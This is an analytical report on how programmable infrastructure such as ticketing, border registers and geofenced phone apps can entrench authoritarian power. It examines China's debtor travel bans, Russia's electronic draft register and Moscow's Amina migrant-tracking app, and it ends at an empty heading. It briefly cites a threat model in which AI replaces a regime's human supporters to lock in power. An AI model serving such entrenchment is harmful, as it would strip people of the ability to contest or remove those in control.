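# Programmable physical infrastructure and authoritarian lock-in: automated control of movement, payments and access

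## What programmable infrastructure is and what lock-in means

Programmable infrastructure means physical or financial systems in which software decides who may use them, and whose operator can change that software remotely, for one person or for everyone. Railway ticketing, border desks, card payments, door locks, station barriers and mobile networks can all work this way. An early, fairly harmless example is Harvard's computer network in the late 1990s, which connected only registered machines, and only members of the university could register one. At the University of Chicago at that time, anyone could plug a laptop into a network socket and go online anonymously.

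In *The Laws of Cyberspace*, Lessig (1998), a legal scholar who had taught at both universities, traced the difference to administrators, since the underlying internet protocols were identical. Chicago's provost, a free-speech scholar, wanted the university to protect speech as strongly as the US Constitution does. Harvard's administrators wanted to control access and chose technology that let them.

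A government that controlled trains, bank cards and doors the way Harvard controls its sockets would have much more power than the university does. Some people fear that such a government could become nearly impossible to remove. Judging that fear requires knowing how these systems work and what "nearly impossible to remove" would mean in numbers.

### The five parts

Every system of this kind has an identifier, a register or model, a rule and a control point. The operator may or may not include a way to reverse decisions.

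The identifier ties a request to a person or a device. At Harvard it was the machine. Other systems may use a passport number, a bank card, a phone or a face. Designers choose how much information the identifier reveals. In a magazine essay, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000), Lessig contrasted a credential that proves a single fact, such as that its holder is an adult, with a "one-card-shows-all" design that also reveals the holder's name, address and citizenship.

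The identifier is linked to either a register or a model. A register is a list of names or devices with something recorded against each, and a list-based rule refuses people whose names are already on it. A model calculates a score from data about the person, and a prediction-based rule refuses or flags people whom the model scores as risky. People on a list can at least ask who put them there and why, but possibly nobody knows why a person got a bad score.

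The rule turns the entry or the score into a yes or a no, and its programmer can make the conditions as specific as they like. In *Regulation by Software* (2005), a study of how rules in code differ from rules in law, the legal scholar James Grimmelmann imagined a drinks machine that empties itself for a customer who pays with a dime in the last five minutes before 4 a.m., on one particular Wednesday each month, and then presses the cola button three times in under eight seconds. Equally arbitrary conditions could decide who can buy a train ticket.

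The control point is where the system permits or refuses a request, such as at a ticket sale, border desk, card payment or barrier. Ortiz Freuler (2025), in *Infrastructural power*, uses the similar phrase "points of control" for the junctures in the internet that let whoever holds them restrict or shape the flow of information. One example is the cable landing stations in the United States through which most of Brazil's traffic to Europe once passed. A control point in the sense used here is smaller, since it handles one person's request.

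Reversal comes last, when someone corrects the entry, lifts the rule or overrides the refusal. A member of Harvard could register a machine and try again, but a visitor could not. A fallback, such as cash or a paper ticket, lets people travel, pay or enter without the programmable system. It makes a refusal bearable but does not reverse it.

The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze described most of this before the technology existed, though he mentions no way to appeal. In *Postscript on the Societies of Control*, Deleuze (1990) retells his collaborator Félix Guattari's idea of a city where residents leave their flat, street or neighbourhood by using an electronic card that raises a barrier. On some days, or between certain hours, the card might not work. Deleuze comments that "what counts is not the barrier but the computer" that tracks each person's position. In terms of the five parts, the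 barrier is only the control point, and an operator who edits the register or the rule can change where people may go throughout the city without touching a gate.

His larger historical argument was that schools, barracks, factories and prisons held people inside for a time and then let them go, whereas the newer kind of control follows people in the open and varies from moment to moment. The essay is a few pages long and offers almost no evidence. Its one working example is the electronic collar that keeps a convicted person at home during set hours.

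### A guard and a program

None of this strictly needs a computer. Tsarist Russia controlled movement with paper internal passports, which recorded the holder's estate, or legal class, and the estate determined where the holder could go. But officials had to read the passports, and a traveller can plead with, bribe or shame an official.

This contrast is central to an appendix in Lessig's later book *Code v2* (2006). He observes that laws need police, prosecutors and courts to have any effect, while a lock needs none of them. Whoever wants to enforce an unjust rule should therefore prefer the lock, because then they "need not depend on the continued agency, loyalty, or reliability of individuals". His example is the American nuclear missile, which was originally designed to rely on crews in the silos to carry out a launch order. Tests showed the army that the crews were increasingly unreliable.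 Wiring every missile to one button on the president's desk would have solved that problem, but it would also have removed the last person able to refuse the order.

Grimmelmann accepts the comparison with a lock but thinks it understates what software can do. A program is automatic and immediate, as a lock is, but it can also draw far finer distinctions than any physical barrier and handle each additional case with almost no extra work. A guard, by contrast, needs roughly a thousand times as long to check a thousand travellers as to check one. Travellers also cannot plead with a program. It uses only the facts its programmer anticipated, so someone on the way to a dying parent cannot enter that fact unless the form has a box for it. A programmer who hears the story and regrets the rule can change it only for later travellers.

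Grimmelmann himself notes that software breaks in ways concrete does not: an intruder can turn it against its owner, and a tiny fault can stop the whole system at once. Automated control also still depends on people to type in the names, repair the barriers and turn up when a passenger climbs over one. The opportunity for bribery or mercy shifts from the gate to the registry office, where fewer people work and each of them can alter more.

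Someone also has to compile the register. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) uses the term "legibility" for states' long effort to make their populations readable to officials through permanent surnames, standard measures, land surveys and population registers. A stark example he gives is Amsterdam under German occupation. In January 1941 the German commissioner for the city demanded an inventory of where its Jews lived, and twenty officials had a first overview ready within ten days, as Design Museum Den Bosch's *Mapping Modernity* (2023) describes. By May the municipality had drawn a map on which each dot stood for ten Jewish residents, according to Anne Frank House's *The Amsterdam municipality maps out where the Jews live*. The occupiers eventually deported sixty-five thousand people.

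The Dutch population registry was exceptionally thorough, and the officials used it for a purpose it had not served before. This was repurposing, which means using a system for an aim other than the one it was introduced for. The work took twenty officials ten days, whereas a query on a modern database would take seconds.

Scott argues that legibility amplifies whatever a state already means to do, so in principle the same map could have helped to feed the people it located. Registers also underpin vaccination and poor relief. By his account, the great disasters of state planning also required a faith in remaking society by design, an authoritarian government willing to force the design through, and a civil society too weak to resist. Scott is less forgiving of errors in official documents, which can outlast and outweigh a truth that nobody wrote down.

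The political theorist Langdon Winner argued that equipment can itself be political, apart from the people who run it. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) distinguishes technologies whose design or arrangement settles a dispute from technologies that seem to require a particular kind of authority to run. Winner's famous example of the first kind is the low bridges over the Long Island parkways, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Relying on Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses, the official who built them, Winner writes that Moses wanted to keep out twelve-foot buses and so the poor and Black New Yorkers who rode them. Other scholars dispute that account of Moses's motive, but the mechanism does not depend on it, because a bridge too low for buses still blocks them after its builder has died.

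A low bridge blocks every bus and is expensive to raise, whereas software can stop a single passenger on the bus, and the next government can rewrite it in an afternoon. Programmable systems are therefore easy to undo and just as easy to repurpose, so it is far from obvious that they last longer than concrete.

### Lock-in

The term "lock-in" comes from writing about the long-run future of humanity. Its fullest definition is in Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), *AGI and Lock-in*, which examines whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would allow institutions to last for millions of years. They call an institution stable if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. Lock-in is an event that takes some important feature of the world from real uncertainty about its long-run outcome to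 a much smaller set of outcomes with any serious chance. So that these probabilities don't depend on personal opinion, they use the forecast of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours run their course, and who still treats things like the weather as chance.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes existential catastrophe as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and he defines lock-in in terms of key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. If a dictator promotes only officers who would never want a coup, the army has the guns to remove him but will not do it. To apply Ord's definition, one must first decide whether the officers count as able to make the change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this question by asking only how likely the change is.

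They admit that, as a result, their definition does not distinguish a society that entrenched its first rash idea from one that has thought carefully and is unlikely to change its mind but remains willing to.

The essay *What is lock-in?* summarises Ord's three kinds of unrecoverable dystopia (undesired, enforced and desired). The undesired kind comes close to the subject of this report, because people do not want the world they live in but the structure of society makes it almost impossible for them to coordinate a change. Control over travel, payment and entry would make such coordination harder, since people who cannot meet or pay each other have trouble organising.

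### Entrenchment, and the arithmetic

Entrenchment is a much more modest idea than lock-in. It means a fall in h, the yearly chance that those in power will be removed. If h stays the same every year, the probability that a regime survives t years is (1−h)^t, because it has to survive each year in turn.

| Yearly chance of removal | Still in power after 50 years | Still in power after 1,000 years | Even odds of removal by about |
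|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 13% | practically nil | year 17 |
| 2% | 36% | 1 in 600 million | year 34 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 37% | year 693 |

Halving a regime's yearly risk of falling from 4% to 2% nearly triples its chance of lasting fifty years. That is a disaster for the people living under it, but it is nowhere near lock-in. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the regime will very probably outlive most of its adult subjects, but it is more likely than not to fall within a thousand years. On the scale Finnveden and colleagues have in mind, a 95% chance of lasting a million years would need a yearly risk of about one in twenty million.

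A constant h is a simplification that overstates the regime's chance of survival, because the risk of removal rises sharply at certain times, such as when a leader dies or a war goes badly. If a regime with a 0.1% annual risk of removal goes through a single crisis year in which that risk is 30%, its chance of reaching year fifty drops from 95% to 67%.

The source of the risk also matters. Finnveden and colleagues divide the past causes of instability into foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technological and social change, and rebellion from within. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. If, for illustration, half of a regime's 4% annual risk of falling came from internal rebellion, a system that stopped every rebellion would cut the risk to 2%. The regime would still have only a 36% chance of lasting fifty years.

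Entrenchment can still lead to lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant group could first secure a few decades of stability and use them to secure a few centuries more, without any single moment at which the future becomes fixed. Their case for extreme stability rests on AI that can replace the regime's human supporters, which is far more capable than a ticket barrier that checks people against a list. But they think it plausible that less capable AI, or the right mix of other technologies, would be enough.

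### Contestability

The arithmetic does not distinguish a popular constitution from a police state with the same h. The difference lies in what the people under them can still do. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person, a court or a later government to learn of, challenge, reverse or switch off a decision or a system. Finnveden and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that a good institution might be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

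The definition covers both individual decisions and the system as a whole. A traveller refused by mistake needs to find out that a rule was the cause, then reach someone with authority to correct the entry soon enough to make the trip. At the level of the system, someone also needs to be able to challenge the rule itself, narrow it or end it. Either safeguard can exist without the other. An operator might fix every misspelt name on a list but never hear objections to the list itself, and a parliament might be free to abolish a system that gives its individual victims no hearing.

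Winner's account of technical choices applies to whole systems. A community first decides whether to adopt a technology and then decides on its features, and he thought the later choices could matter as much as the first. Lessig added in a 2000 essay that somebody always makes these choices, because people write the code. The open question is whether the public has any part in them.

A government can abolish a control system and a later one can restore it. The Bolsheviks had promised to abolish Russian passports and did so soon after taking power. About fifteen years later, with starving peasants about to flood the cities in search of food, Stalin brought the passports back, and the restrictions on peasants lasted through the 1970s. Stalin's officials had to issue the documents again, but if a government turns off a programmable system and keeps its register and gates, its successor has much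 less to do to restore it.

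## Travel bans enforced at the ticket desk and the border

China and Russia both stop some of their own citizens from travelling by checking identity documents against a register. In China, courts register people who have disobeyed a judgment, usually by not paying a debt, and booking software then refuses to sell them plane and fast-train tickets. In Russia, military enlistment offices register young men they have summoned, and border guards turn them back. Both bans are list-based, like the US No Fly List. A definite event puts a person on the register, and neither government needs AI to choose its targets. The two systems therefore give a fair idea of what a register and identity checks can do on their own, and how they fail.

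### No national score

China has no national score for citizens, although many people abroad believe that the government gives everyone a single score and that a low one keeps a person off planes and trains. Brookings' *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real* attributes the misunderstanding partly to translation, because the Chinese term for ordinary financial credit reporting is often translated as "credit scoring". The official social credit system does not itself produce scores. Agencies instead blacklist particular people and companies for fairly serious offences, such as fraud or heavy pollution.

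In *China's social credit score*, Brussee, an analyst at the research institute MERICS, quotes claims from European parliamentary debates and online commentary, including one that anybody whose score falls to 950 faces re-education. Brussee calls the score "more bogeyman than reality". An essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog criticises a scholarly definition of social credit on similar grounds. The definition requires many kinds of everyday behaviour to feed one overall score, which matches neither Chinese law nor practice.

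Official evaluations do exist for companies. A March 2025 policy document from the General Offices of the CPC Central Committee and the State Council, *关于健全社会信用体系的意见* (2025), bases the management of business credit on a "comprehensive public credit evaluation". It also covers government bodies, which can lose access to public funds if they break their commitments. The rule that keeps individuals off planes is much simpler and usually starts with a court judgment.

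### How a Chinese court keeps someone off a plane

Someone who loses a lawsuit and does not comply with the judgment receives an enforcement notice with a deadline. An administrative penalty can start the same process. If the person misses the deadline, the court may restrict their "high-level consumption". According to *Restriction on High-level Consumption in China* (Li 2019), this rules out all air travel, the fastest (G-series) trains, first-class seats on D-series trains, soft sleeping berths, star-rated hotels, golf courses, buying a home and expensive private schools for the person's children. Hard seats and hard berths on ordinary trains remain available.

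If the debtor is a company, the order can also cover its legal representative and whoever actually controls it. *严格区分失信、失能被执行人 最高法发布典型案例* (Zhang, 2025) describes a case published by the Supreme People's Court in which a company head tried to avoid this by naming their mother, who was nearly ninety, as the legal representative.

The court launched the public blacklist, a separate and harsher measure, in 2013. China Justice Observer's *7 Tips on the List of Dishonest Judgment Debtors in Chinese Courts* (2018) gives six grounds for listing someone. The main one is refusing to comply with a judgment despite being able to. Others include hiding property, resisting enforcement with forged evidence or violence, and breaking a consumption order. Anyone can search the list, which shows each person's name, sex, age, identity number and unmet obligation. A debtor can therefore be barred from flying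 without being on the public list, but can be added to it for flying anyway.

Ticket sellers identify buyers by their identity card or passport number. China's civil aviation authority gives Chinese airlines the names of restricted people. According to three lawyers whose findings Li reports, when a restricted person tries to book, the airline's system displays a notice that it cannot create the order or print the ticket. If the person still obtains a ticket, airport security or border inspection may stop them. The rules did not bind foreign airlines in 2019, so a restricted person already abroad could probably buy a seat on one of them, even for a flight to China.

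The top court began working with the rail and aviation authorities in June 2014, according to China Daily (2016). In July 2015 it also barred defaulters from high-speed trains, as Xinhua's *China bars defaulters from taking high-speed trains* (2015) reported. Officials then published running totals of refusals. The first set below is from China Daily, the second from Xinhua's *More than 170,000 defaulters banned from senior management positions in China* (2017), and the third from Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019).

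| Running total up to | Plane ticket refusals | Train ticket refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2016 | 4.7 million | 1.55 million |
| November 2017 | 8.7 million | 3.4 million |
| July 2019 | about 27.3 million | nearly 6 million |

These figures count refusals, not people. By July 2019 courts had listed more than 14.5 million people, so the average was fewer than two refused plane tickets each over about five years. Refusals of plane tickets rose from roughly 270,000 a month between the first two dates to roughly 950,000 a month between the last two, while refusals of train tickets stayed at about 130,000 a month. Growth in the list should have raised both. Repeated attempts by the same people could inflate the count, as could websites that query the airline system several times for one booking. It is safest to treat the 27.3 million figure only as a sign that the check ran on a very large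 scale.

Meng Xiang, then head of enforcement at the top court, told China Daily that the aim was to make defaulters "feel inconvenienced in every aspect of their lives". In *Life as one of China's 13 million 'deadbeats' means slow trains*, Dai describes David Kong's journey to Chongqing, which took more than 30 hours on a hard sleeper. A flight would have taken three hours and a high-speed train about twelve. Because listed people are allowed on slow trains, the Chinese ban is a penalty on time and comfort. They can still get to a funeral or a protest in another province, but probably a day late.

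### Getting off the Chinese list

Most debtors know that a court is pursuing them, because each stage of the case should produce a notice. Li concedes that a court may have the wrong address, so someone can lose by default without hearing of the lawsuit. People can check for a restriction on the court's website, but in 2019 the search accepted only Chinese names and identity-card numbers, which excluded foreigners.

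The ordinary way off the list is to comply. Someone who can pay but refuses stays listed indefinitely. People listed on other grounds stay on for two years, and a court can add one to three more for serious violence or for several kinds of misconduct at once. A name also comes off if the creditor asks in writing and the court agrees, if repeated searches find no assets, or if a court reopens the original judgment. Rules from 2016 gave officials three days to delete the name of someone who had complied (Xinhua, 2016). The court's own provisions also let a listed person ask the enforcing court to correct a mistake and then ask the court above it to review the decision, but the entry stays in force during that second review.

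Li names three ways to get a consumption order lifted: paying the debt, giving the court a guarantee, or getting the creditor's consent. None of these helps a debtor who has no money and whose creditor won't consent. Under the rules as they stood in 2019, a court could take such a debtor off the public list because it had found no assets, but the debtor could still be barred from buying a plane ticket.

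The court has since tried to distinguish debtors who refuse to pay from those who can't. Under the guidance Zhang describes, judges should keep debtors with no assets off the list and may give a struggling business one to three months' grace before listing it. In 2024 courts added 2.457 million entries, 23.4% fewer than the year before, and removed 2.821 million. China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* (2025) presented the shrinking list as evidence that more people were obeying the courts.

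The decline continued in 2025. The state-television report *最高法:保持对失信行为高压态势* (Xi, 2026) gives 2.34 million entries and 2.67 million removals, again counting a person once for each listing. The Supreme People's Court's annual report to the national legislature, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), reports a further 5.2% fall in the number of people on the list. Shao Changmao of the court's enforcement department calls the trend a "positive signal" that the measures work (Cao, 2026, *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*). But the court had also told judges to list fewer people, which would have reduced entries even if debtors had behaved exactly as before. The published figures do not separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of the measures on debtors.

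The same caution applies to the court's main evidence that blacklisting makes people pay. The court counts 18.85 million people who met their obligations under this pressure between the start of the list and the end of 2025. Zhang's slightly earlier figure includes people who reached a settlement with the creditor. There is no comparison group, and courts can also freeze accounts and seize property, so some of these people would have paid anyway. The list very likely has some effect, though, since a business traveller who can't fly has a strong reason to settle.

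### Scalpers, in-laws and medical leave

China Daily's *China's top court doubles down on strict rulings* (2023) reported that Mao Lihua, a deputy head of enforcement at the court, said in May 2023 that some defaulters had got around the ticket check by buying plane and high-speed train tickets from scalpers. This would not work if every sale were checked against every document a person holds, so presumably some bookings go through under an identifier that the airline or railway does not connect to the restricted name.

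Cao reports that Gu, a debtor in Jiangsu province, bought air and high-speed rail tickets illegally, made 25 trips abroad to places such as the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, and spent 300,000 yuan. Because the court had frozen his bank account, he linked his parents-in-law's cards to the payment app WeChat and made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each. A court eventually convicted him. Courts convicted 4,461 people of defying judgments in 2025, about one for every 520 new entries on the blacklist, so the software handles most cases without a prosecution.

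Other violations look less like defiance. Huanqiu's *多人违反"限高令"乘机被拘留* describes a man named Hu, on the list since 2023, who flew from Beijing to Chengdu in August 2025 because the slow train would have made him late for an urgent contract. He took the slow train home. The county court fined him 500 yuan and told him that he could have asked it to lift the restriction for the trip. Travellers in China who are blocked by the automated system can therefore still ask a judge for an exemption, if there is time before the flight.

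Debtors can abuse that discretion. A debtor named Di told a court that cancer treatment required trips to Beijing. The court temporarily lifted the restrictions, and Di went to gamble in Hong Kong and Macau, according to Zhang. Police later detained Di, who was then prosecuted. Cases like this give judges a reason to doubt debtors who really are sick, though the top court has kept the exception.

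### Other blacklists, and exit bans

Li lists several reasons besides court debt that a person may be unable to fly in China: offences at airports or on aircraft, refusing to pay tax one can afford, misusing public funds, social insurance violations and illegal securities trading. The rules on this list include no explicitly political offence. A flight ban for a past violation ends after a year, while a ban for an unmet obligation lasts until the person meets it.

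An exit ban, unlike a consumption order, applies at the border and stops a person from leaving the country by any means of transport. The 2016 rules on defaulters told authorities to "restrict defaulters from going abroad", but Gu's 25 trips suggest that a consumption order does not by itself stop someone from leaving. China's 2012 Exit and Entry Administration Law is broader. A court can bar someone with an unsettled civil case from leaving, and government departments can bar a citizen whose departure they think might endanger national security or national interests. The second ground requires neither a court judgment nor a debt, and it is the one that most clearly allows bans on political targets.

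Courts can also put critics on the debtor list. Liu Hu, a journalist who had accused officials of corruption, lost a defamation suit and found in 2017 that he could not buy a plane ticket. The airline system treated the judgment like an unpaid debt. A government that controls its judges can therefore block critics from travelling without a separate political blacklist, and the court's totals do not show how many people were listed this way. Brookings, which rejects the myth of the score, thinks that any use of social credit to further restrict speech and association "deserves monitoring".

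### Russia's draft register

When Russia called up reservists for the war in Ukraine in 2022, a man could avoid the army fairly easily by leaving the country or by ignoring the summons, which at worst cost him a fine of 3,000 rubles. Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as 'nonsense.'* (2026) describes how the government closed these gaps. An April 2023 law introduced "temporary measures" to make people report to the draft office. Before that law, officials had to deliver a summons in person. In October 2023, the government raised the maximum fine tenfold.

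According to *Electronic military register*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), the new system's register includes a man's registered and actual address, marital status, education, job, health, police record, tax and pension records, property and vehicles. Enlistment offices request data from hospitals, educational institutions and the Interior Ministry. Border guards can see whether a man has a summons, and the system automatically notifies his enlistment office when he enters Russia. Russia keeps a separate register of foreigners.

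According to EUAA's *Delivery of conscription summonses*, the ban on leaving Russia begins the day an enlistment office posts a summons in the register. The law treats the summons as delivered after seven days, whether or not the man has opened it, so he may be unable to leave for up to a week before it legally counts as delivered.

A man who fails to report within 20 days of the date in his summons is supposed to face a second set of bans. He may not drive, register a vehicle or property, take out a loan or register as a sole trader. These bans affect payments and ordinary work, so on paper the Russian system goes well beyond travel. The exit ban lasts until he reports to the office. Before November 2025, an office could set the appointment months ahead and keep a man in the country until then. An amendment that month limited the wait to 30 days, according to Meduza's *Russia's conscription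 system will become year-round starting January 1*.

Observers disagree about when the register began to work. The government opened it in three regions in November 2024. In May 2025 Idite Lesom, an exiled nonprofit that helps men avoid service, noticed that the website was no longer labeled a test, and The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Fully Launches Digital Call-Up System* reported a nationwide launch. By the end of October 2025 the lawyer Artem Klyga had recorded electronic summonses in 20 regions. Later reports date the full launch to March 2026.

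### Refusals at Russian airports

The first known refusal dates from September 2025, but it may not have happened. A 28-year-old man said that he received a notice on 8 September to attend a medical examination on 22 October, and that an exit ban appeared on the military register's website at once. He went to Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport anyway, for a holiday he had planned since May. He said passport control officers told him that the ban was in their database and that they had not seen such a case before. IStories' *Russia Implements First Travel Ban Due to Military Register* (2025) reported his account along with a warning from the Movement of Conscientious Objectors, a Russian group, that it might be fake because the notice in his photograph did not name an enlistment office.

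At the end of December 2025, Meduza found that the system was only partly working. Klyga said that most men who received a summons could still leave the country without trouble. The secondary bans were hardly applied because, Klyga explained, nobody had written the rules for activating them. One reader who had received formal notice of restrictions in November could still take out loans. Meduza also reported on an IStories investigation into a cyberattack on the register's developer. The leaked material revealed a way to quietly delete certain men's records, cancel their summonses and hide them from conscription lists. It is unclear whom the military wanted to protect, but the function is a good example of bribery or favouritism shifting from checkpoint staff to those who control the registry.

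Enforcement of the exit ban had increased greatly by the summer of 2026. The Moscow Times' *Призывники стали жаловаться на невозможность выехать из России* (2026) reports that 73 conscripts who had tried to cross the border contacted Idite Lesom between 18 and 31 August. Fifty had left and 23 had not. This refusal rate of nearly a third is probably too high for conscripts in general, because men who were stopped have more reason to contact such a group than men who got out. Even so, 23 refusals are far more than the single doubtful case of a year earlier.

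One man who had lived in Indonesia for several years came to Russia for two weeks and could not go back. Another checked the register before a flight from Moscow to Yerevan and found no ban, but the border guard told him there was one, and when he checked again a few minutes later, the register showed it. A man from Novosibirsk learned of his summons only after guards had stopped him. The enlistment office lifted the ban, but two days later guards stopped him again because their system still showed it. One conscript crossed the land border into Kazakhstan even though the register showed an exit ban and other restrictions against him.

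All of these failures probably have the same cause. The register that a traveller can check and the database that a guard checks are separate copies, and a change to one takes minutes or days to reach the other, if it arrives at all. Lifting a ban helps only once every copy has been updated.

On 2 September 2026 border guards at Krasnodar airport applied the ban to a reservist, although IStories had explained a year earlier that it covered only conscripts, meaning men of 18 to 30 who still owed military service and had no deferment. The Moscow Times' *В России начали ограничивать выезд запасников за границу по решению военкоматов* (2026) describes him as a 24-year-old from the Rostov region who had finished his service in 2024. In November 2025 he had obeyed a summons to update his records, and the enlistment office had given him a mobilisation order, but the register recorded that he had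 not appeared. The guards handed him a notice of the ban, which he had not seen in the register before the trip. Idite Lesom cautioned against concluding from one case that the government now restricts all reservists.

The law may well permit the same measures during mobilisation. Meduza notes that the 2023 article does not mention mobilisation, but argues, partly from a technical specification for the register that IStories had published, that the authorities clearly intend the measures to apply then too. If so, a system introduced for the annual draft could be repurposed for a mass call-up.

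There is much less evidence that the loan, driving and property bans have been enforced. The man who crossed into Kazakhstan could see such measures against his name, which proves that offices were imposing them on paper, but not that any bank or traffic officer acted on them.

### Purpose, coverage, error and appeal

The Chinese list enforces court rulings, and most debtors can settle the matter by paying, whereas the Russian register is meant to supply soldiers during a war. Conscripts have mostly not gone to fight in Ukraine, but Meduza reports that some died guarding the border and that commanders have pressed others to sign contracts with the Defence Ministry. Men facing conscription therefore have far more reason to evade the system than debtors who want to take faster trains, and the Russian government has a correspondingly strong reason to keep tightening it.

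The two systems restrict almost opposite kinds of travel. China bars defaulters from faster transport inside the country, but they may still be able to fly abroad on a foreign airline. Russia lets conscripts travel anywhere inside the country but bars them from leaving. China publishes its totals of blacklist entries and refusals, and publicity is part of the punishment. The best available count for Russia comes from 73 people who wrote to a nonprofit.

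Mistakes also have very different consequences in the two systems. In China, wrong information can put an innocent person on a slow train for a day. In Russia, it can separate a man from his home abroad, and he often finds out at the desk minutes before departure, too late for any remedy. Some routes around the border controls remain, but they are unreliable. Of 11 men who told Idite Lesom that they had tried to leave through Belarus, seven failed.

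The Russian system is harshest when someone tries to get a ban lifted. A conscript can challenge the summons and the restriction, or he can report to the enlistment office. Reporting is simpler, but it puts him in front of the people he was avoiding, even if the entry against him is an error. The reservist in Krasnodar had already reported, and was banned because a record falsely said he had not. A Chinese debtor who pays has met the whole demand, whereas a Russian who reports for a medical examination may leave the office with a date for starting his service.

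The system has not stopped everyone from leaving. Litvinova's *Some Russians are fleeing abroad, citing draft fears* found people still leaving in September 2026 amid rumours of a new mobilisation. In October the Interior Ministry was considering a rule that would stop some men earlier, when they apply for a passport for foreign travel. Officials could refuse to accept an application from a man of draft age who has no military ID, according to Meduza's *Russian men of draft age could be denied passports for foreign travel* (2026), which cites the state news agency TASS. Men without a passport for foreign travel could still enter Kazakhstan and Armenia, which admit Russians on the internal passport that every adult carries.

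## Rules that depend on where a person is

The Chinese and Russian travel bans work at a ticket desk or a border post, where the system can refuse people only when they ask for something. Once people carry phones that report their position, an operator can apply a rule to them anywhere. The usual tool is a geofence, a boundary drawn in software that triggers a rule when a person or device crosses it or stops reporting a position. Moscow makes many foreign residents install an app that relies mainly on detecting when a phone stops reporting its position. Russia also restricts mobile internet area by area, which affects everyone there.

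### How a geofence works

The most accurate way for a phone to find its position is by satellite. The phone measures how long signals from at least four satellites took to arrive, converts the times into distances, and calculates the one place that fits. Under open sky the result is usually within about five metres. Tall buildings reflect the signals and can push the error to tens of metres, and underground the phone may not get a position from satellites. A phone can also compare the Wi-Fi networks around it with a database of where those networks are, which in a city is typically accurate to tens of metres. The mobile network can identify which mast a phone is using, but that may only narrow the position to a few hundred metres in a city or several kilometres in the countryside.

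Software then checks whether the position is inside the boundary. For a circular boundary, it checks whether the distance to the centre is less than the radius. For an irregular shape, a common method is to draw an imaginary line outwards from the position and count how often it crosses the boundary. An odd number means the position is inside.

Finally, a rule attaches an action to the result. A rental scooter company, for example, draws a zone around a pedestrian street, and any scooter that enters it slows to walking pace. Delivery firms use the same test to log a van's arrival at a depot. The home-detention collar in Deleuze's essay relies on a geofence around a single address.

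Location errors matter most near the boundary. If a phone's error in the direction of the boundary follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 metres, someone standing 10 metres inside will appear to be outside in about 16% of readings, or roughly four false exits a day if the phone reports every hour. At 30 metres inside, the rate drops to about one false exit a month. Designers can require several outside readings in a row before the system acts, though it will then detect real departures later. This helps much less if a nearby tower block distorts every reading in the same way. A false exit may delay a scooter rider by only a few seconds, but the consequences are much more serious if the police receive the readings.

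### The Amina app

Amina is a phone app that sends the location of foreigners in Moscow and the surrounding region to Russia's Interior Ministry. Vladimir Putin signed the law behind it in May 2025, and the experiment runs from 1 September 2025 to 1 September 2029, according to the Eurasian Economic Commission's *С 1 сентября 2025 года по 1 сентября 2029 года в Москве*. At first it covered workers who could enter Russia without a visa from nine countries: Uzbekistan, Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan, Armenia, Kazakhstan, Georgia, Azerbaijan, Moldova and Ukraine. Belarusians, minors and diplomats are exempt.

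According to the consultancy Konsu Group's article-by-article summary, a worker goes to the city's migration centre at Sakharovo for fingerprinting and a photograph, registers in the app, consents to the processing of phone and location data, and tells the police where they actually live. The law defines this as the place a person regularly uses for sleep and rest, even if it has no address. Anyone who moves must report the new place within three working days.

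Under the old system, landlords had to notify the authorities about migrants living in their property. Troitskiy, in *On New Methods, Regulations, and Technologies for Surveillance of Foreign Citizens*, a report for the human rights organisation Memorial, acknowledges that fictitious registration papers were widely sold and that many people lived somewhere other than their registered address. A phone's position is harder to fake than a paper form, though a worker could leave the phone with a friend. Other laws make that riskier. Since January 2025 a foreigner's SIM card must be linked to one handset, and the buyer must supply biometric data. A law of April 2025 forbids people to pass phones or SIM cards to anyone but relatives, except in certain emergencies.

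If a phone sends no location for more than three working days after the last check, the Interior Ministry cancels its owner's registration at the migration centre. Being away from the declared address is not a legal ground for cancellation, but it can lead to other trouble. By December 2025 the police had used the Amina app to prosecute more than 440 people for giving false information, according to www1.ru's *More than 440 people punished thanks to the "Amina" application* (2025), which relies on police statements.

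Losing registration does not automatically put a person on the national register of controlled persons, the list that brings the heaviest penalties. The ministry adds the name only if the person also has no legal grounds to be in Russia, according to SecurityLab's *«Амина» выходит из Москвы* (2026). Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, described a harsher rule on television. He said that if the app is not working on a migrant's phone, the city considers that the migrant has broken the rules and is liable to expulsion, as the Moskva news agency reported in *Собянин: «Амина» помогает бороться с нарушениями в сфере миграции*. A worker with a valid permit and a broken phone is safe under the law but liable to expulsion under the rule Sobyanin described, and it is unclear which rule a police officer would apply.

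Regaining registration is also awkward. Fragomen's *Russia* (2026), an alert from an immigration law firm, says that people who lose their registration must register an address again through Amina or risk a fine or deportation. Someone who lost registration because their phone broke therefore needs a working phone to get it back. Shortly before the launch, IStories' *In Moscow and Moscow Oblast, Migrants Will Be Required to Install an App* (2025) found that there was no iPhone version, no website and no way to submit the data at a police station. The only option the city's website gave was to get the app working again as soon as possible.

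Dozens of users complained in the app store that Amina required an update they could not find, rejected their phone number, or drained the battery. One asked what night-shift workers should do if they could not confirm their location from home. Another asked whether to run around the courtyards when satellite interference gave the wrong location. Officials left such questions unanswered or referred people to a hotline.

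Russian law generally requires consent before anyone collects personal data. The Amina app includes a consent request, but people who refuse cannot register, so the consent means little. In Asia-Plus' *Russia to track migrant workers via mobile app* (2025), Damelya Aythozhina of Human Rights Watch says the app probably fails tests of necessity and proportionality under Russian and international law.

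### The register of controlled persons

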